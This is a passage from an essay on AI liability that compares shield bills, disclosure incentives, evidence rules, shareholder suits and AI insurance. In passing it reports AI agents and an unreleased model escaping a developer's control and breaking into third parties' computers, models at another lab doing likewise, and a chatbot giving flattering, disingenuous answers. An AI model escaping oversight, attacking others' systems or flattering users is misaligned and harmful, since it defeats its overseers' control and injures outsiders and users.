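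| Illinois SB 3444 | No, unless the damage reached $1 billion | No, because one death is too few |
| SB 813, first version | No, because the agents were uncertified and the state is not claiming for an injury | Yes, for personal injury claims, including those based on strict liability |
| SB 813, rebuttable presumption | No, for the same reasons | Negligence claims only, until the plaintiffs produced contrary evidence |
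| SB 813, as signed | No; a suitable audit could be relevant evidence | No; a suitable audit could be relevant evidence |

Ball's plan would lead to disputes over what counts as "misuse". In its formal answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI argued that their son's death resulted from his misuse of ChatGPT. If a court accepted that, a certificate would block the parents' tort claims but not their consumer protection claims. The Florida State University victims would be in a worse position, because a mass shooting is clearly misuse.

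The first version of SB 813 would have made the most difference in *Raine*. If ChatGPT had been certified at the time, the family would have lost their injury claims unless they could prove intentional misconduct. Under the later presumption, evidence that OpenAI had compressed months of testing into a week would probably have let the negligence claim continue.

A suit over an epilepsy death shows how narrow the RISE Act's protection for developers would have been. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's medication. The bill would have protected OpenAI only if a doctor had been using ChatGPT to treat her.

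SB 3444 is the closest in subject to California's case because it covered models that, without human direction, do things that would be crimes if a person did them. If the agents had done $1 billion of damage, OpenAI might have claimed the bill's protection. But the state accuses OpenAI of acting "knowingly", and the bill did not protect reckless developers. The conditions for protection also concerned what a developer had published by the time it released a model, and OpenAI never released the prototype that did most of the damage.

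These shields would therefore have mainly blocked lawsuits by injured people and their families, while leaving developers exposed to suits by state attorneys general. A legislature could extend a shield to government suits, but the state would then lose its own means of punishing a company that obtained a certificate dishonestly.

### Whether silence is safer

A company that is open about its mistakes still gives plaintiffs evidence to use against it. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its GPT-4o model had given "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. OpenAI had published that explanation after withdrawing a faulty update. A lawyer who saw the complaint might advise another company to withdraw a faulty update without explaining why.

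The same complaint shows why that advice might not work, because it also quotes statements that OpenAI did not choose to publish. Former OpenAI safety researchers said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and an employee described the rushed testing. Similarly, OpenAI could not have kept the July attack secret, because Hugging Face detected it independently.

Suppose a developer finds a flaw that later causes $100 million of harm. If it had published the finding, victims would win 60% of the time, at an average cost of $60 million. If the finding stayed secret, they would win 40% of the time, at an average cost of $40 million. But if the secret came out, they would win 80% of the time and the jury would triple the award, at an average cost of $240 million. Secrecy is cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. Once a victim sues, pretrial discovery probably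 makes that chance much higher.

The California case suggests that a developer that avoids this risk by never looking for the flaw could still be sued, at least if it has promised to monitor its models, because the state treats OpenAI's failure to notice the escapes as part of the wrong. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue on this ground, which is an argument for making certain tests compulsory instead of relying on companies' promises.

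Anthropic is a possible comparison because it also disclosed break-ins by its models, but California's November suit named only OpenAI. Bonta may have given Anthropic credit for coming forward, or may have thought its incidents were less serious. The state has also said it is monitoring the rest of the industry, so it may still sue Anthropic. Comparing the number of suits against each company is no more conclusive, because OpenAI has far more users than most of its rivals and so more people who might be harmed.

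### Keeping safety reports out of evidence

Courts generally do not let a plaintiff use safety improvements a company made after an accident to prove that it had been negligent, because otherwise companies might put off repairs. OpenAI's new isolation measures should therefore not count as proof that the company was careless with its old ones. But many courts do not extend the rule to a company's report on what went wrong, and California does not apply it to strict liability claims.

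Congress went further in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. A plaintiff cannot use the report a company sends to the government under that law, or drafts made only to prepare it. Logs and other records that the company made for other reasons remain available. A similar rule for AI incidents would let a developer describe a failure frankly without giving plaintiffs a report they could use in court. The freight company could still try to prove its case from the underlying records, which a broader privilege might prevent it from using.

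Who receives the report also matters. OpenAI gave its figure of more than 80 incidents to the official who then sued it. American pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information with the aviation regulator. A developer would probably be more open with a body like CAISI, which tests models but does not prosecute companies, than with an attorney general.

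The protection should not cover what a company tells the public. A court cannot decide whether OpenAI's claims about monitoring were false if nobody may present them as evidence. Developers would still have to publicly report some incidents so that customers and rivals could respond.

### Claims by investors

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 also exposed it to lawsuits from shareholders. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can recover losses if the offering documents contained a material misstatement. They do not have to prove that the company was careless or meant to deceive anyone. If a share sold at $100 is worth $70 when they sue, the company can owe up to $30, minus any part of the loss that it proves was caused by something other than the misstatement.

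The safe harbor for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering. Courts have their own doctrine that protects a forecast with specific warnings, so careful disclosure of AI risks is still useful. But a warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as merely possible. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, on that basis after it repeated old warnings about security without mentioning a newly discovered privacy flaw. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic had disclosed its models' break-ins before it went public, which should make it harder for investors to claim it hid them.

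Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf. After the 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to pursue a claim that Boeing's board had no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety, and the case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. Verification could be particularly useful in such cases, because a board that regularly received independent safety assessments and acted on them would have a strong defense against the claim that it wasn't paying attention. Ignoring those assessments would greatly weaken its defense.

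Investors can sue over an AI accident without being its victims, which partly makes up for the weak position of strangers like the freight company. But investors' losses depend on the share price, so a harm that costs the public billions and the company very little would give them little to claim.

### What insurers exclude and cover

Insurers began to withdraw from AI risks before most of these suits were filed. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes an ordinary business liability policy's cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Insurers paid the settlement in the suit against Boeing's board, but an exclusion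 like Berkley's could leave directors to pay for a similar suit themselves.

The largest developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Anthropic had recently agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, five times the $300 million reported for OpenAI's policy.

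No insurer could take over much of the risk in *California v. OpenAI*. California bars insurers from paying penalties or restitution when the Attorney General sues under the Unfair Competition Law, and it does not let companies insure against punitive damages. Insurers therefore can't use lower premiums to reward a developer for avoiding that kind of suit, so the developer has to recognize the benefit itself.

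Some insurers base their decisions on technical assessments, but mainly when covering businesses that use AI or sell applications built on it. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold insurance against AI systems performing worse than promised, after its own specialists examine the systems. Armilla, a Canadian company, assesses a model before providing a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy can pay for losses if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

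The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded in 2025, comes closest to what supporters of verification want. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, combines an outside audit with repeated technical tests, and the company uses the results to arrange insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained insurance this way in early 2026.

An insurer can price these risks because failures are fairly frequent and each costs a limited amount. If a voice agent gives customers wrong information, there will soon be enough complaints to show whether the audit was reliable. A frontier developer's insurer would have to price the chance that an unreleased model attacks a third party's computers, and audits cannot yet turn test results into a yearly probability.
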